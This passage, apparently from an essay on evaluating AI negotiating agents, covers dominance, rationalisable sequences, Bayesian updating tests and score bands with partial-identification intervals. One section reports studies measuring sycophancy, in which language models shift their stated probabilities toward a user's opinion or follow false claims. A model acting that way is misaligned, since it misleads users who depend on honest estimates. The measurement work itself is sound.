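Some mistakes about beliefs are ordinary, though, and belong in the set. In the earlier example, the buyer and seller are each stubborn with probability 0.1. Suppose the seller wrongly thinks the buyer puts the seller's chance of being stubborn at 0.01. The seller then considers itself the weaker side and, if rational, gives in at once with probability 0.91. A buyer who knows about the mistake should wait, and loses 3.3 by giving in immediately, though a buyer who doesn't know loses nothing, judged by its own beliefs. A seller could easily make this mistake if it had recently become tougher and didn't realise the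 buyer had heard.

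## Behaviour that no prior can justify

If the evaluator allows every prior from 0 to 1, a buyer in the seller example can excuse almost any concession by claiming to have been nearly certain that the seller was firm. The few verdicts that remain are useful because nobody can overturn them by proposing a different prior.

### Single moves

A move is an error under every prior only if it is *dominated*, meaning that some alternative does better against every type of counterpart. Walking away dominates paying 105 for an item worth 100, so the loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's tests are errors under any prior. When the seller asks 80, accepting dominates bidding 85.

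The better alternative may be a random choice. For instance, a suitable mixture of accepting 80 and offering 60 beats the hedged offer from the earlier sections, which brings the buyer 8 from a firm seller and 30 from a flexible one. As de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) explain in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, Wald and Pearce proved that if an action isn't the best choice under any belief, some mixture of actions does better in every state of the world.

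"Every prior" still means every prior over the types on the evaluator's list. If the list has only firm and flexible sellers, a final offer of 70 is a mistake, because accepting 80 a quarter of the time and otherwise offering 60 does better against both types. If the list also includes sellers who would take 70 but not 60, a buyer who expects to meet mostly such sellers should offer 70.

The verdict also depends on the buyer's attitude to risk. Suppose the buyer's satisfaction is the square root of its surplus, so that it dislikes gambles, and it thinks the seller is firm with probability 0.3. The hedged offer then gives an average satisfaction of 4.68, compared with 4.47 for accepting and 4.43 for offering 60, so the buyer should choose it. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that greater aversion to risk never makes justifiable behaviour unjustifiable. An evaluator who assumes the agent cares only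 about expected surplus may therefore condemn a move that a more cautious agent could defend.

### Sequences of moves

Most concessions come after several other moves, and a sequence of moves can look worse than it is. In an example by de Oliveira and Lamba, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, for 1 per round. The project returns 4 if the company invests in both rounds and conditions are good.

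| | Don't invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad conditions | 0 | −1 | −2 |

An executive who invests and then pulls back may have invested on good news and pulled back when bad news arrived. Both decisions can be reasonable, even though together they lose 1 whatever the conditions and critics might say that not investing would certainly have been better.

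The general question is what an analyst can conclude from an agent's sequence of actions when the analyst knows the agent's payoff from each sequence in each state, but not the agent's prior or what the agent learned along the way. A sequence is *rationalisable* if an optimising agent would choose it with positive probability under some prior and some flow of information.

The answer uses *deviation rules*, which replace each sequence of moves the agent might have chosen with another. The replacement at any moment can depend only on the moves so far. "Don't invest if you are going to pull back later" is not valid because the executive doesn't yet know about the bad news. "Never invest" is valid, but it lowers the executive's payoff by 2 whenever conditions are good and the original plan was to invest twice.

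The theorem of de Oliveira and Lamba is that a sequence is not rationalisable if and only if a single deviation rule

1. does strictly better than that sequence in every state, and
2. does no worse than any other sequence in any state.

One account of the agent's prior and information is enough to defend a sequence. Without the theorem, the evaluator would have to rule out every possible account to show that a sequence cannot be defended. The theorem reduces this to finding a single deviation rule, which a linear program can search for.

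In a second example, the theorem does rule out some behaviour. A firm can bet on one of two technologies and earns 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. It can also wait, but its payoff is then multiplied by a factor δ below 1. The firm gets at most 5δ if it waits, whereas tossing a coin at once gives it 4 on average whichever technology is right. If δ is below 4/5, no prior and no information can justify waiting. If δ is at least 4/5, waiting is justified for a firm that considers the technologies equally likely to be right and expects to learn which one is.

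### Holding out and then paying 80

The waiting example also applies to the seller who demands 80. Suppose the buyer delays its decision by one round, which multiplies its surplus by δ. At best, the buyer learns the seller's type during that round and gets 20δ from a firm seller or 40δ from a flexible one.

Instead of waiting, a buyer could accept 80 at once with probability 2/3 and otherwise make the final offer of 60. This deviation brings the buyer 13.3 on average from a firm seller and 26.7 from a flexible one. If δ is below 2/3, each figure is more than the buyer could get from that type of seller by waiting, so waiting another round is rigidity under every prior. If δ is at least 2/3, a buyer who thinks the types equally likely and expects to learn the seller's type by waiting gets 30δ on average, which is at least the 20 from deciding now.

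With milder discounting, such as δ = 0.9, a buyer who waits for a round and then pays 80 gets 18, when it could have had 20 at the start. The buyer may have waited in the hope that the seller would give way, so an evaluator who called this a certain mistake would be making the same error as the executive's critics.

A buyer can't be disappointed every time, though. If it waits and then pays 80 in a share *g* of its negotiations and 60 in the rest, its average surplus is 18*g* + 36(1 − *g*). If *g* is above 8/9, this is less than the 20 it would get by accepting at once. By the same reasoning, de Oliveira and Lamba find that at most 2/3 of executives can rationally invest and then pull back. Never investing would raise the payoff of each of these executives by 1 and lower that of each of the others by at most 2, so it would be better on average if more than 2/3 pulled back. Exactly 2/3 pull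 back if good and bad conditions are equally likely and the right amount of news arrives between the rounds, so the bound can't be lowered.

They also give a bound for the technology example, 3 − 2/δ, which their introduction describes as the largest share of firms that can rationally wait. That wording can't be right, because in their own story about learning the answer, every firm waits. The later derivation shows that the bound applies to firms that wait and then all bet on the same technology. It is 1/2 when δ is 4/5 and 0.78 when δ is 0.9.

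Tests based on frequencies require more assumptions than tests of a single sequence. The agents' prior has to match the actual mix of cases. A buyer who wrongly expects half of all sellers to give way, in a market where none do, will wait and then pay 80 every time, even though each decision is right given the buyer's belief. The cases also have to be independent. If every executive sees the same good news followed by the same bad news, all of them will invest and then pull back. 100 buyers bargaining with one stubborn seller provide much less evidence than 100 buyers who each face a different seller.

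The original theorem also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect what it learns, but a buyer who accepts 80 never hears the seller's next reply. De Oliveira and Lamba report that Makris and Renou have extended the theorem to such cases, but nobody has yet extended the results on frequencies. The two bounds for the buyer don't need the extension, because accepting 80 or offering 60 at once requires no further information.

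### What choices reveal about updating

A sequence that fails the theorem's test shows that the agent chose badly, but not that the agent violated Bayes' rule. As de Oliveira and Lamba note, agents who violate the rule could produce exactly the same sequences as agents who follow it, if they consider the same states possible.

Choices alone may never reveal a failure of updating. Deb and Renou (2021) describe a result by Shmaya and Yariv about an agent who receives signals and repeatedly reports which state it thinks is most likely. Unless the analyst restricts what the signals could mean, Bayesian updating can explain any series of reports. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) similarly concludes that someone who is free to choose how signals and states are related can present essentially any updating rule as an application of Bayes' rule.

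Suppose that a buyer becomes less convinced that the seller is firm each time the seller insists. Bayes' rule requires this reaction if the buyer believes that firm sellers state their price once while bluffers keep repeating it. To call the reaction irrational, the evaluator has to assume something about the evidence, for example that a firm seller is at least as likely to insist as a flexible one. This is much weaker than assuming a particular prior or bluff rate, and it is enough for some useful tests.

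### Several negotiations, one prior

As the discussion of indeterminate beliefs showed, no single prior justifies both accepting 80 after one insistence and holding after three. Accepting after one requires a prior of at least 1/3, while holding after three requires a prior of at most 1/9.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the bluff rate. For a bluff rate *b*, the concession is justified only if the prior odds are at least *b*, and the holding only if they are at most *b*³. Since *b*³ is smaller than *b* for any bluff rate between 0 and 1, no prior justifies both. More generally, if each insistence is some evidence of firmness, an agent who concedes after few insistences and holds after many has made at least one mistake. Only the verdict against accepting at once held across the bluff rates tried in an earlier section. Looking at two negotiations together adds a second verdict that holds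 whatever the bluff rate.

The evaluator can also calculate the agent's minimum loss. With a bluff rate of 0.5, the total loss from the two decisions is smallest at a prior of 1/3, where conceding was correct and holding firm lost 12, and at a prior of 1/9, where holding firm was correct and conceding lost 12. Every other prior gives a higher total, so the agent lost at least 12, though the evaluator can't say which decision was wrong.

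The agent must have had no reason to change its prior between the two negotiations. A person who has just heard that most sellers bluff may sensibly hold out longer with the next seller. This condition is easier to meet with language models, because an evaluator can start each negotiation with no memory of the others.

When there are many negotiations, the evaluator can also compare the agent's choices with a known mix of sellers. *Revealed Information* (2024) gives a method for testing whether any information could explain how often a decision maker takes each action, given its payoffs and prior. In one example, the method shows which combinations of preferences and prior beliefs about reoffending fit a judge's bail decisions.

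In the seller example, the buyer should accept 80 only when its posterior probability that the seller is firm is at least 1/2. If the buyer's prior is correct, its posteriors average out to that prior. If it then accepts in 90% of negotiations, its average posterior, and therefore its prior, must be at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. So when 40% of sellers are firm and the buyer knows this, it can justify accepting in at most 80% of negotiations, regardless of the bluff rate, the seller's tone of voice or any private hints. When 10% are firm, the limit is 20%.

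Deb and Renou propose a test for evaluators who don't even know the agents' payoffs. Two employers read the same applications, and each invites every candidate whose chance of being productive exceeds that employer's own threshold. If the first invites a man whom the second rejects, the first must have the lower threshold. But if the second also invites a woman whom the first rejects, the second must have the lower threshold. Both can't be true, so either the employers don't share beliefs or their thresholds depend on the applicant's sex. Deb and Renou suggest using the test to look for discrimination.

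An evaluator could give two models the same pair of transcripts, one with a calm seller and one with a pressing seller. If one model concedes only to the pressing seller and the other only to the calm one, the same contradiction arises, but the models may be interpreting tone differently. Deb and Renou point out that any set of choices is rationalisable once agents can have unrestricted private signals. A model's training gives it something like private information about what tone means.

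### The same evidence from different speakers

Comparing an agent with itself removes the prior in another way. If we take logarithms of the odds, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of the evidence.

If the evaluator puts an agent in the same situation twice and changes one feature, the prior contributes equally to the agent's log-odds both times and cancels out of the difference. Suppose a pressing tone makes a buyer multiply the odds that the seller is firm by 1.5. After two insistences, the tone raises the posterior from 0.31 to 0.40 if the prior was 0.1, and from 0.73 to 0.80 if it was 0.4. The log-odds rise by 0.41 in both cases, so the evaluator can measure the effect of tone without knowing the prior.

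Atwell and colleagues use this design to study sycophancy. They ask a model how probable some outcome is, given a piece of evidence, under three conditions. In *Abstract*, nobody gives an opinion. In *Third-Party*, the prompt adds that a named person believes the outcome will occur. In *User*, "I" replaces the name. The models forecast how conversations, including negotiations, will end, and judge whether actions are moral or culturally acceptable. The table shows the changes in log-odds when the researchers ask for each probability once.

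| Model | Effect of a named person's opinion | Further effect when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A change of 1.16 would move a probability from 50% to 76%, while a change of 0.07 would move it only to 52%. The effect of the user was statistically significant for all six models. The Third-Party condition matters most for GPT-4o-mini, whose total shift was 0.40. Most of that shift already appeared when someone other than the user expressed an opinion, so anyone comparing only the Abstract and User conditions would have wrongly attributed all of it to the user.

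The ranking of the models is more reliable than the sizes of the effects. When the researchers asked each question five times, the user's effect on the smallest Llama model fell from 1.16 to 0.35. All six models are also small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026.

Atwell and colleagues also measure how far each answer is from the posterior implied by the model's own stated probabilities. For example, if a model playing the buyer gives a prior of 0.4 and a bluff rate of 0.5, its posterior should be 0.57 after the counterpart insists once. If it answers 0.75, its error is 0.18, whatever the correct prior is.

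Before anyone expressed an opinion, the typical error ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral. The user's opinion increased the error where the model's probability was already too high, by 0.03 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini, and reduced it where the probability was too low, by 0.09 for Haiku and 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini. These effects largely offset each other, so the overall error of both models barely changed.

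The researchers regard the improvement as accidental, since social pressure happened to push a stubborn model in the right direction. The increase in error is largely arithmetic. They describe it for cases in which an estimate that was already too high rose further, so only the size of the increase is informative.

### When the speaker's identity is evidence

Changing the speaker isolates sycophancy only if the speaker's identity is not evidence about the answer. A user taking part in a negotiation probably knows more than a stranger about how it will end, so a model that gives the user's forecast more weight may be reasoning correctly.

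Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a formula for this. Their agent follows Bayes' rule but doubts whether the signal means what it is supposed to mean, so it gives a weight τ to the official account of how the signal arises and 1 − τ to an alternative account. Suppose a buyer's τ is 0.5 and, on the alternative account, sellers of either type insist half the time. The buyer then puts the probability of insistence at 0.75 for a firm seller and 0.5 for a flexible one, so an insistence multiplies the odds that the seller is firm by 1.5 instead of 2. With a prior of 0.4, the posterior is 0.50 instead of 0.57. A rational buyer would update more on the same words from a seller it trusted more.

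Experiments on frontier models show that trust in a source affects their answers. Shapira and colleagues added a claim supporting a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that the models would otherwise answer correctly. The models followed the claim most often when it came from an apparently credible source, less often when it came from the user, and least often when it came from a neutral third party. They also followed it more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer.

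The gap between the user's influence and the neutral third party's is consistent with Atwell and colleagues' results, but it doesn't explain why the user has more. Shapira and colleagues therefore kept the speaker the same and changed the audience. The model expected the user to see its answer in one condition and only an independent grader to see it in the other. The audience provides no evidence about whether an answer is true, so a rational agent that cares only about accuracy should answer both audiences alike. The models followed the user's false claim about equally often in both conditions, which suggests that they weren't mainly trying to please the user.

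Changing the audience is a cleaner test than changing the speaker, but it is harder to use in bargaining. A buyer has a good strategic reason to understate its estimate of a fair price if it expects the seller to read that estimate.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, try to remove the evidence instead. They measure, in log-odds, how far the belief expressed in a model's answer moves with the belief implied by the user's prompt. A score of 20 means the answer moves a fifth as far as the user's position. They fit a separate baseline for each of 349 propositions, so the model's prior opinion of a proposition doesn't affect its score. In conversation, the current flagship models scored from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2).

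The researchers take three precautions to keep the prompts from giving the model new evidence. They use propositions about which a user is unlikely to know anything that the model doesn't. The prompts express attitudes without giving reasons. Two other models then screen the prompts, and the researchers discard any that either model flags. The screening models flagged only 0.6% and 1.5% of prompts, and mostly different ones, so the screen adds less protection than the choice of propositions does.

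That choice isn't available when the question is the seller's lowest price, because the seller knows the answer and the buyer doesn't. An evaluator could test claims about the market instead. Suppose that in one run the seller says similar items sell for 90, and in another an independent price guide gives the same figure. The seller has no special knowledge of these prices and gains if the buyer believes the claim, so the buyer has little reason to trust the seller more than the guide. A buyer who concedes more when the figure comes from the seller is therefore giving weight to pressure.

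### How much beliefs should move

If an agent reports its beliefs throughout a negotiation, the evaluator can test them without deciding what each event meant. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare two quantities. For a belief π about something that is either true or false, they define

- *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in π, and
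- *uncertainty* as π(1 − π), which is largest at 1/2 and zero when the agent is certain.

For a Bayesian, the expected movement of beliefs equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, also be becoming more certain.

Suppose a buyer starts with a 0.25 probability that the seller is firm, and assumes that a seller who isn't firm bluffs half the time. The buyer then expects the seller to insist with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. If the seller insists, the buyer's belief that it is firm rises to 0.40, and if it gives way, the belief drops to 0.

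- Expected movement is 0.625 × 0.15² + 0.375 × 0.25² = 0.0375.
- Uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. It ends at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if the seller insists and at 0 if it gives way, for an average of 0.15. The expected reduction is 0.0375.

When a belief changes from π to π′, movement minus reduction is (2π − 1)(π − π′). A Bayesian's next belief equals their present one on average, so expected movement equals expected reduction.

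The equality holds for any prior and any kind of evidence, provided the prior is correct on average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) specifies that the stated belief must equal the true expected value given what the agent has observed. The table shows what happens if the same buyer keeps its prior of 0.25 and applies Bayes' rule perfectly in three markets.

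| Sellers who are firm | Expected movement | Expected reduction in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0405 | 0.0555 | −0.015 |
| 25% | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.0345 | 0.0195 | +0.015 |

The buyer seems to react too little in the first market and too much in the last, although it updates the same way in all three. An evaluator can avoid this problem by telling the agent the true mix of counterparts, as Liang and Xu do. If the agent isn't told, a failed test shows that its prior or its updating is wrong, but not which.

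One negotiation is rarely enough for the test. Augenblick and Rabin show that an agent who starts with a prior of 1/2 and eventually learns the truth has less than a 5% chance of movement above 2.69. Each swing between 0.3 and 0.7 adds only 0.16, so exceeding that limit would take 17 swings. Pooling negotiations is more practical. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to have a total movement of at least 3, which takes about 80 one-round negotiations in the example with a prior of 0.25.

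Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement in beliefs than reduction in uncertainty. They would expect this excess from people who over-react to news or neglect their prior. People who under-react, or who cling to what they already believe, tend to show too little movement. *Martingale Score* (2025) looks for clinging in language models with a related test of whether a model's prior belief predicts the direction of its next change. The model's beliefs are becoming entrenched if high ones tend to rise further and low ones to fall further.

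A language model's stated probabilities vary from one answer to the next. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that this noise can make a rational agent appear to over-react. If each stated belief contains a random error with variance σ², the errors add 2σ² to the expected movement at every step but leave the expected reduction in uncertainty unchanged. With a standard deviation of 0.1, they add 0.02 per step, more than half of the 0.0375 in the example. Asking five times and averaging the answers would cut this to 0.004 if the errors are independent.

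The test also cannot detect a faulty update from a belief of exactly 1/2, because 2π − 1 is then zero and movement equals reduction whatever the agent does next. A buyer who jumped from 0.5 to 0.75 in every negotiation would pass, even though the rises and falls in its beliefs should cancel out on average. In the seller example, 1/2 is also the belief at which conceding becomes the better choice. An evaluator looking for capitulation should therefore check separately whether beliefs that start near 1/2 drift upwards.

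## Reporting score bands instead of point scores

A concession that is justified under some prior may still reduce the negotiator's payoff under others, and a published score should reflect both facts. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier negotiation tests for reducing performance to a single ranking, and report six headline measures instead. But each measure is one number, calculated for one mix of counterparts. A *score band* is the range of scores an agent receives across the priors in the prior set.

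### The band for a single decision

The score here is the loss, so lower is better. With priors from 0.1 to 0.4 and a bluff rate of 0.5, the seller example gives these bands:

| Decision | Loss at a prior of 0.1 | Loss at a prior of 0.4 | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 80 before any insistence | 16 | 4 | 4 to 16 |
| Accept 80 after two insistences | 7.7 | 0 | 0 to 7.7 |
| Offer 60 after two insistences | 0 | 9.1 | 0 to 9.1 |
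| Hedged offer after two insistences | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1 to 6.0 |
| Offer 60 before any insistence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a band includes zero, at least one reasonable prior makes the decision correct. Of the three decisions at the top of the table, only accepting 80 at once has a band that excludes zero, so only that decision supports an accusation.

The hedged offer's loss is smallest at a prior of 0.2, which is inside the range. For a single decision between two types of seller, the largest loss is always at one end of the range, but the smallest may be at a tipping prior, so the evaluator has to check both ends and any tipping prior in the range.

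### Three verdicts

Each decision gets one of three verdicts, depending on its band:

- *Deviation under every prior*: the lower end is above zero.
- *No deviation under any prior*: the upper end is zero.
- *Undetermined*: the lower end is zero and the upper end is above zero.

An undetermined verdict is more useful when reported with its score band. For example, after three insistences, accepting 80 and offering 60 are both undetermined, but the band is 0 to 1.2 for accepting 80 and 0 to 13.7 for offering 60.

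The evaluator should report how many episodes received each verdict for each situation the agent faced. A single percentage for the whole test can mislead, because it depends on which situations the test includes. If every episode called for a decision after exactly two insistences, a buyer who always accepted 80 or offered 60 would receive a verdict of "undetermined" in every episode. Percentages are therefore comparable only between agents that faced the same situations.

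### Adding up losses under a common prior

Suppose a buyer accepts 80 from one seller and offers 60 to another, each after two insistences. The score bands are 0 to 7.7 and 0 to 9.1, which add up to 0 to 16.8.

No single prior produces a total loss of 16.8, though. The concession loses 7.7 only if 10% of sellers are firm, and the final offer loses 9.1 only if 40% are. If the two sellers come from the same market and the buyer knew the same things about both, the same prior has to apply to both decisions. The total loss is then 7.7 at 10%, zero at 20% and 9.1 at 40%, which gives a band of 0 to 9.1.

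Adding bands that were computed separately can also hide an error. The buyer from the earlier sections accepts after one insistence and holds after three. The separate bands for these decisions are 0 to 12.7 and 0 to 13.7. Their sum is 0 to 26.4, which includes zero, so it looks as if the buyer may have done nothing wrong. When both decisions are scored under the same prior, the band for the total is 12.0 to 13.7, which excludes zero.

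The evaluator should therefore add up the losses at each prior before taking the lowest and highest totals. Even the highest total can occur at a prior inside the range rather than at either end, so it is safest to calculate the total loss across the whole range.

A common prior is not always appropriate. If the buyer could see that one seller had a market stall and the other had a shop, it could reasonably use different priors for them. The evaluator should then use one prior for each group of sellers that looked alike to the buyer.

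### Ranking agents whose bands overlap

One buyer accepts 80 immediately in 50% of its negotiations, and another does so in 75%. Neither makes any other mistake. Depending on the prior, the first buyer's average loss is between 2 and 8, and the second's is between 3 and 12. The second buyer loses more under any given prior, even though the bands overlap for most of their length.

But the first buyer is better under every prior. At a prior of 0.1, the first buyer's loss is 8 and the second's is 12. At 0.4, the losses are 2 and 3. The bands overlap only because the first buyer's loss at one prior can exceed the second buyer's loss at another. To compare two agents, the evaluator should subtract their losses at each prior and report the band for the difference, which here runs from 1 to 4 in the first buyer's favour.

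For other overlapping bands, the ranking depends on the prior. A buyer who always accepts after two insistences has a band of 0 to 7.7 for that decision, and one who always offers 60 has a band of 0 to 9.1. The first is better for priors above 0.2 and the second for priors below it, so the smaller upper end doesn't make the first buyer better overall.

### Uncertainty that more episodes do not reduce

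A band of 2 to 8 could come from 100 negotiations or from 10,000. Running more negotiations reduces uncertainty about how often the buyer concedes at once, but not about how common firm sellers were supposed to be, so the evaluator has to report the two uncertainties separately.

Economists call a quantity *partially identified* if even unlimited data of the kind available would narrow it only to a range. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, work through the case of an average with some values missing. Suppose the evaluator has lost the records of 20% of the negotiations, and the buyer conceded in 60% of the rest. The overall share of concessions is then

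0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (share of concessions in the lost records).

The last share could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the total is between 48% and 68%. Running more negotiations makes the 60% estimate more precise, but the range stays 20 points wide as long as a fifth of the records are missing.

The unknown in this calculation is one number for the whole group of lost records. The corresponding unknown in a score band is the share of firm sellers, which is another reason to use a common prior for the whole group.

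### Combining the band with sampling error

A confidence interval for a partially identified quantity extends both ends of the estimated range to allow for sampling error. Imbens and Manski distinguish an interval that contains the whole range with a given probability from one that contains the true value with that probability. The interval for the true value can be shorter because, if the range is wide, the true value can be close to at most one end, so sampling error can make the interval miss it on only one side.

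For 95% confidence, their interval extends each end by *C* times that end's standard error, where *C* solves

Φ(*C* + *width* ÷ *s*) − Φ(−*C*) = 0.95.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *width* is the width of the band and *s* is the larger of the two standard errors. If the band is much wider than the sampling error, *C* is 1.64. As the width approaches zero, *C* rises to the usual 1.96. An evaluator who always used 1.64 would get close to 90% confidence instead of 95% when the band was very narrow.

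Here are the results for the buyer who accepts at once half of the time:

| | 100 negotiations | 10,000 negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated band | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| Standard errors of the two ends | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.02 and 0.08 |
| 95% interval for the loss at the true prior | 1.67 to 9.32 | 1.97 to 8.13 |
| 95% interval for the whole band | 1.61 to 9.57 | 1.96 to 8.16 |

The right interval depends on what the prior set represents. If the share of firm sellers has a true value that the evaluator doesn't know, the interval for that value is appropriate. If the set contains all the priors the buyer could reasonably have held, no single member is the true one, and the interval should cover the whole band. The difference is small in this example, so an evaluator who is unsure can report the wider interval.

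Stoye (2020) explains in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* that the interval for the true value is valid if the estimated upper end can never fall below the estimated lower end and some other regularity conditions hold. He urges users to check the ordering condition before they see any data. A score band meets it if both ends come from the same transcripts, since the highest loss can't be less than the lowest. The band could fail it if the evaluator estimated the two ends from separate sets of negotiations. Stoye's own interval is designed for such cases.

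The estimates of the two ends must also be roughly normally distributed. This can fail when several priors nearly tie for the lowest loss, because which one gives the estimated minimum may change from sample to sample. A simple alternative is to calculate an ordinary 95% interval at each prior and report the range that covers all the intervals. Whichever prior is right, its interval contains the true loss 95% of the time, so the combined range does so at least as often.

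*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) also uses Imbens–Manski intervals, under three different assumptions about missing data. It reports that the technical condition for the general version is hard to verify, but that a version without the condition gave nearly identical intervals. Ignoring partial identification can make intervals much less reliable. In simulations in *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016), standard 90% intervals contained the whole range only about 66% of the time.

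An evaluator who is also unsure of the bluff rate has a range of possible losses at each prior, and so needs an interval for the whole curve of losses across priors. *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to functions like this one.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Psychologists have a similar problem when the same data can reasonably be analysed in several ways. In a *multiverse analysis*, they run all of these analyses and report every result. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, reanalysed a study that had found that the link between women's fertility and religiosity depended on whether they were in a relationship. The study had required choices such as which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile, and the effect was statistically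 significant in only seven of the 120 reasonable combinations of such choices.

In the follow-up study, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant effect. Steegen and colleagues recommend reserving judgment in such cases unless there are good arguments for particular choices. The undetermined verdict is likewise a way of reserving judgment on a concession.

A *specification curve* displays these results by sorting the estimates by size and marking below each one the choices that produced it, so readers can see which choices matter most. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) applies the method to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 reasonable analyses, the estimated effect ranged from one death fewer to 12 more, and only 37 analyses supported the original finding with statistical significance.

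The curve of loss against prior serves the same purpose for a concession. It is easier to read because priors, unlike choices about outliers and control variables, have a natural order, and the tipping prior marks exactly where the verdict changes.

Simonsohn and colleagues also test whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect. They shuffle the hurricanes' names many times and rerun every analysis on each shuffled dataset. Score bands need no such test of the priors, because an accusation requires the score under every prior to support it, a rule closer to Leamer's extreme-bounds analysis.

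With either method, it is a mistake to read the share of results that support a concession as the probability that the concession is right. Accepting 80 after two insistences, for example, doesn't have a two-thirds chance of being right just because two thirds of the prior range supports it. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) warns against the same mistake in multiverse analysis. It distinguishes *probabilistic* uncertainty, which comes from a limited sample, from *possibilistic* uncertainty, which comes from several defensible choices. A result isn't more likely to be true just because it occurs under more of those choices.

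### Are bands too wide to be useful?

If most decisions are undetermined, readers may feel they have learned little. Sometimes little can be concluded, and a point score based on one prior would hide this. But a band that includes zero still limits how much the agent can have lost.

An evaluator can also use a wide band to see what to improve. Steegen and colleagues suggest "deflating" a multiverse through better measurement and more precise theory. In bargaining, the evaluator could collect data on how common firm sellers are, or tell the agent the mix of counterparts, which leaves only one prior in the set.

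*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) raises the more serious objection that the results of unjustified choices can obscure those of justified ones. An analysis with five choices and two options for each has 32 combinations. If one option is clearly better in every case, only one combination, about 3%, is fully justified, so an average over all 32 means very little.

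Score bands don't involve averaging, but a single bad prior can change the verdict. If the evaluator extends the range from 0.4 to 0.5, the band for accepting 80 at once becomes 0 to 16 and no longer supports the accusation. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend analyzing doubtful options separately and labeling that analysis exploratory. An evaluator could likewise publish a main band for the well-supported priors and a second, wider band that includes the doubtful ones.

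### Can an evaluator manipulate the width?

A company that sells a negotiating agent would benefit from a wide prior set, because it excuses more decisions, while a competitor would prefer a narrow one. The evaluator should therefore publicly register the prior set, the bluff rates and the permitted moves before the test. Short and colleagues recommend the same for multiverse analyses, since researchers could otherwise drop those with unwelcome results.

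Registering a single prior would not be enough. Steegen and colleagues point out that a choice made in advance can still be arbitrary, and that readers can't see what the other choices would have produced. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole specification curve, and an evaluator can register the whole range of priors in the same way.

Even so, a company could register a conveniently wide range, especially if earlier tests have shown how its agent behaves. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes having many people contribute the options, because researchers can still selectively add or omit some. Buyers and sellers with no stake in the agents could propose priors for a negotiation test.

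If the range is badly chosen, readers can still check each verdict against their own priors, provided that the evaluator publishes the tipping priors.

### What if users need a ranking?

Score bands may not settle which of two agents to choose. The best remedy is to publish each agent's loss at several priors. A company that knows its suppliers rarely bluff, or that few of them are firm, can then find the ranking for its own market. If one agent is better at every prior in the set, everyone who accepts that set can rank it first. Otherwise, the evaluator should publish the prior at which the order changes.

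A user who has no idea which prior applies still needs a decision rule, such as minimax regret. But the user can choose the rule, and the evaluator doesn't have to build it into the score.

### A sample report

Suppose an evaluator tests a buyer in 200 negotiations, requiring a decision after a set number of insistences. The buyer, an invented one, decides as follows:

| Insistences | Accepts 80 | Offers 60 | Tipping prior | Verdict on accepting | Verdict on offering 60 |
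|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 0.50 | deviation | no deviation |
| 1 | 22 | 18 | 0.33 | undetermined | undetermined |
| 2 | 28 | 12 | 0.20 | undetermined | undetermined |
| 3 | 34 | 6 | 0.11 | undetermined | undetermined |
| 4 | 36 | 4 | 0.06 | no deviation | deviation |

The published report could then read:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Prior set, registered in advance | 10% to 40% of sellers are firm |
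| Bluff rate | 0.5, with 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 as checks |
| Permitted moves | accept 80 or make a final offer of 60 |
| Deviation under every prior | 14 of 200 (7%): 10 capitulations and 4 cases of rigidity |
| No deviation under any prior | 66 of 200 (33%) |
| Undetermined | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Average loss per negotiation, common prior | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Same band with 95% allowance for sampling error | 0.9 to 4.2 |
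| Average loss at priors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 3.6, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.7 |
| Deviation under every prior at bluff rates of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 | 16%, 16% and 47% |
| Deviation under every prior at all four bluff rates | 10 of 200 (5%), all of them acceptances before any insistence |

The lowest average loss, 1.4, occurs at a prior of 1/3. The 14 clear deviations account for less than half of it, so if the buyer had a single prior, some of the 120 undetermined decisions must also have been mistakes, though the evaluator can't tell which. Adding the bands decision by decision would not have shown this, since it gives an average loss of 0.3 to 5.0.

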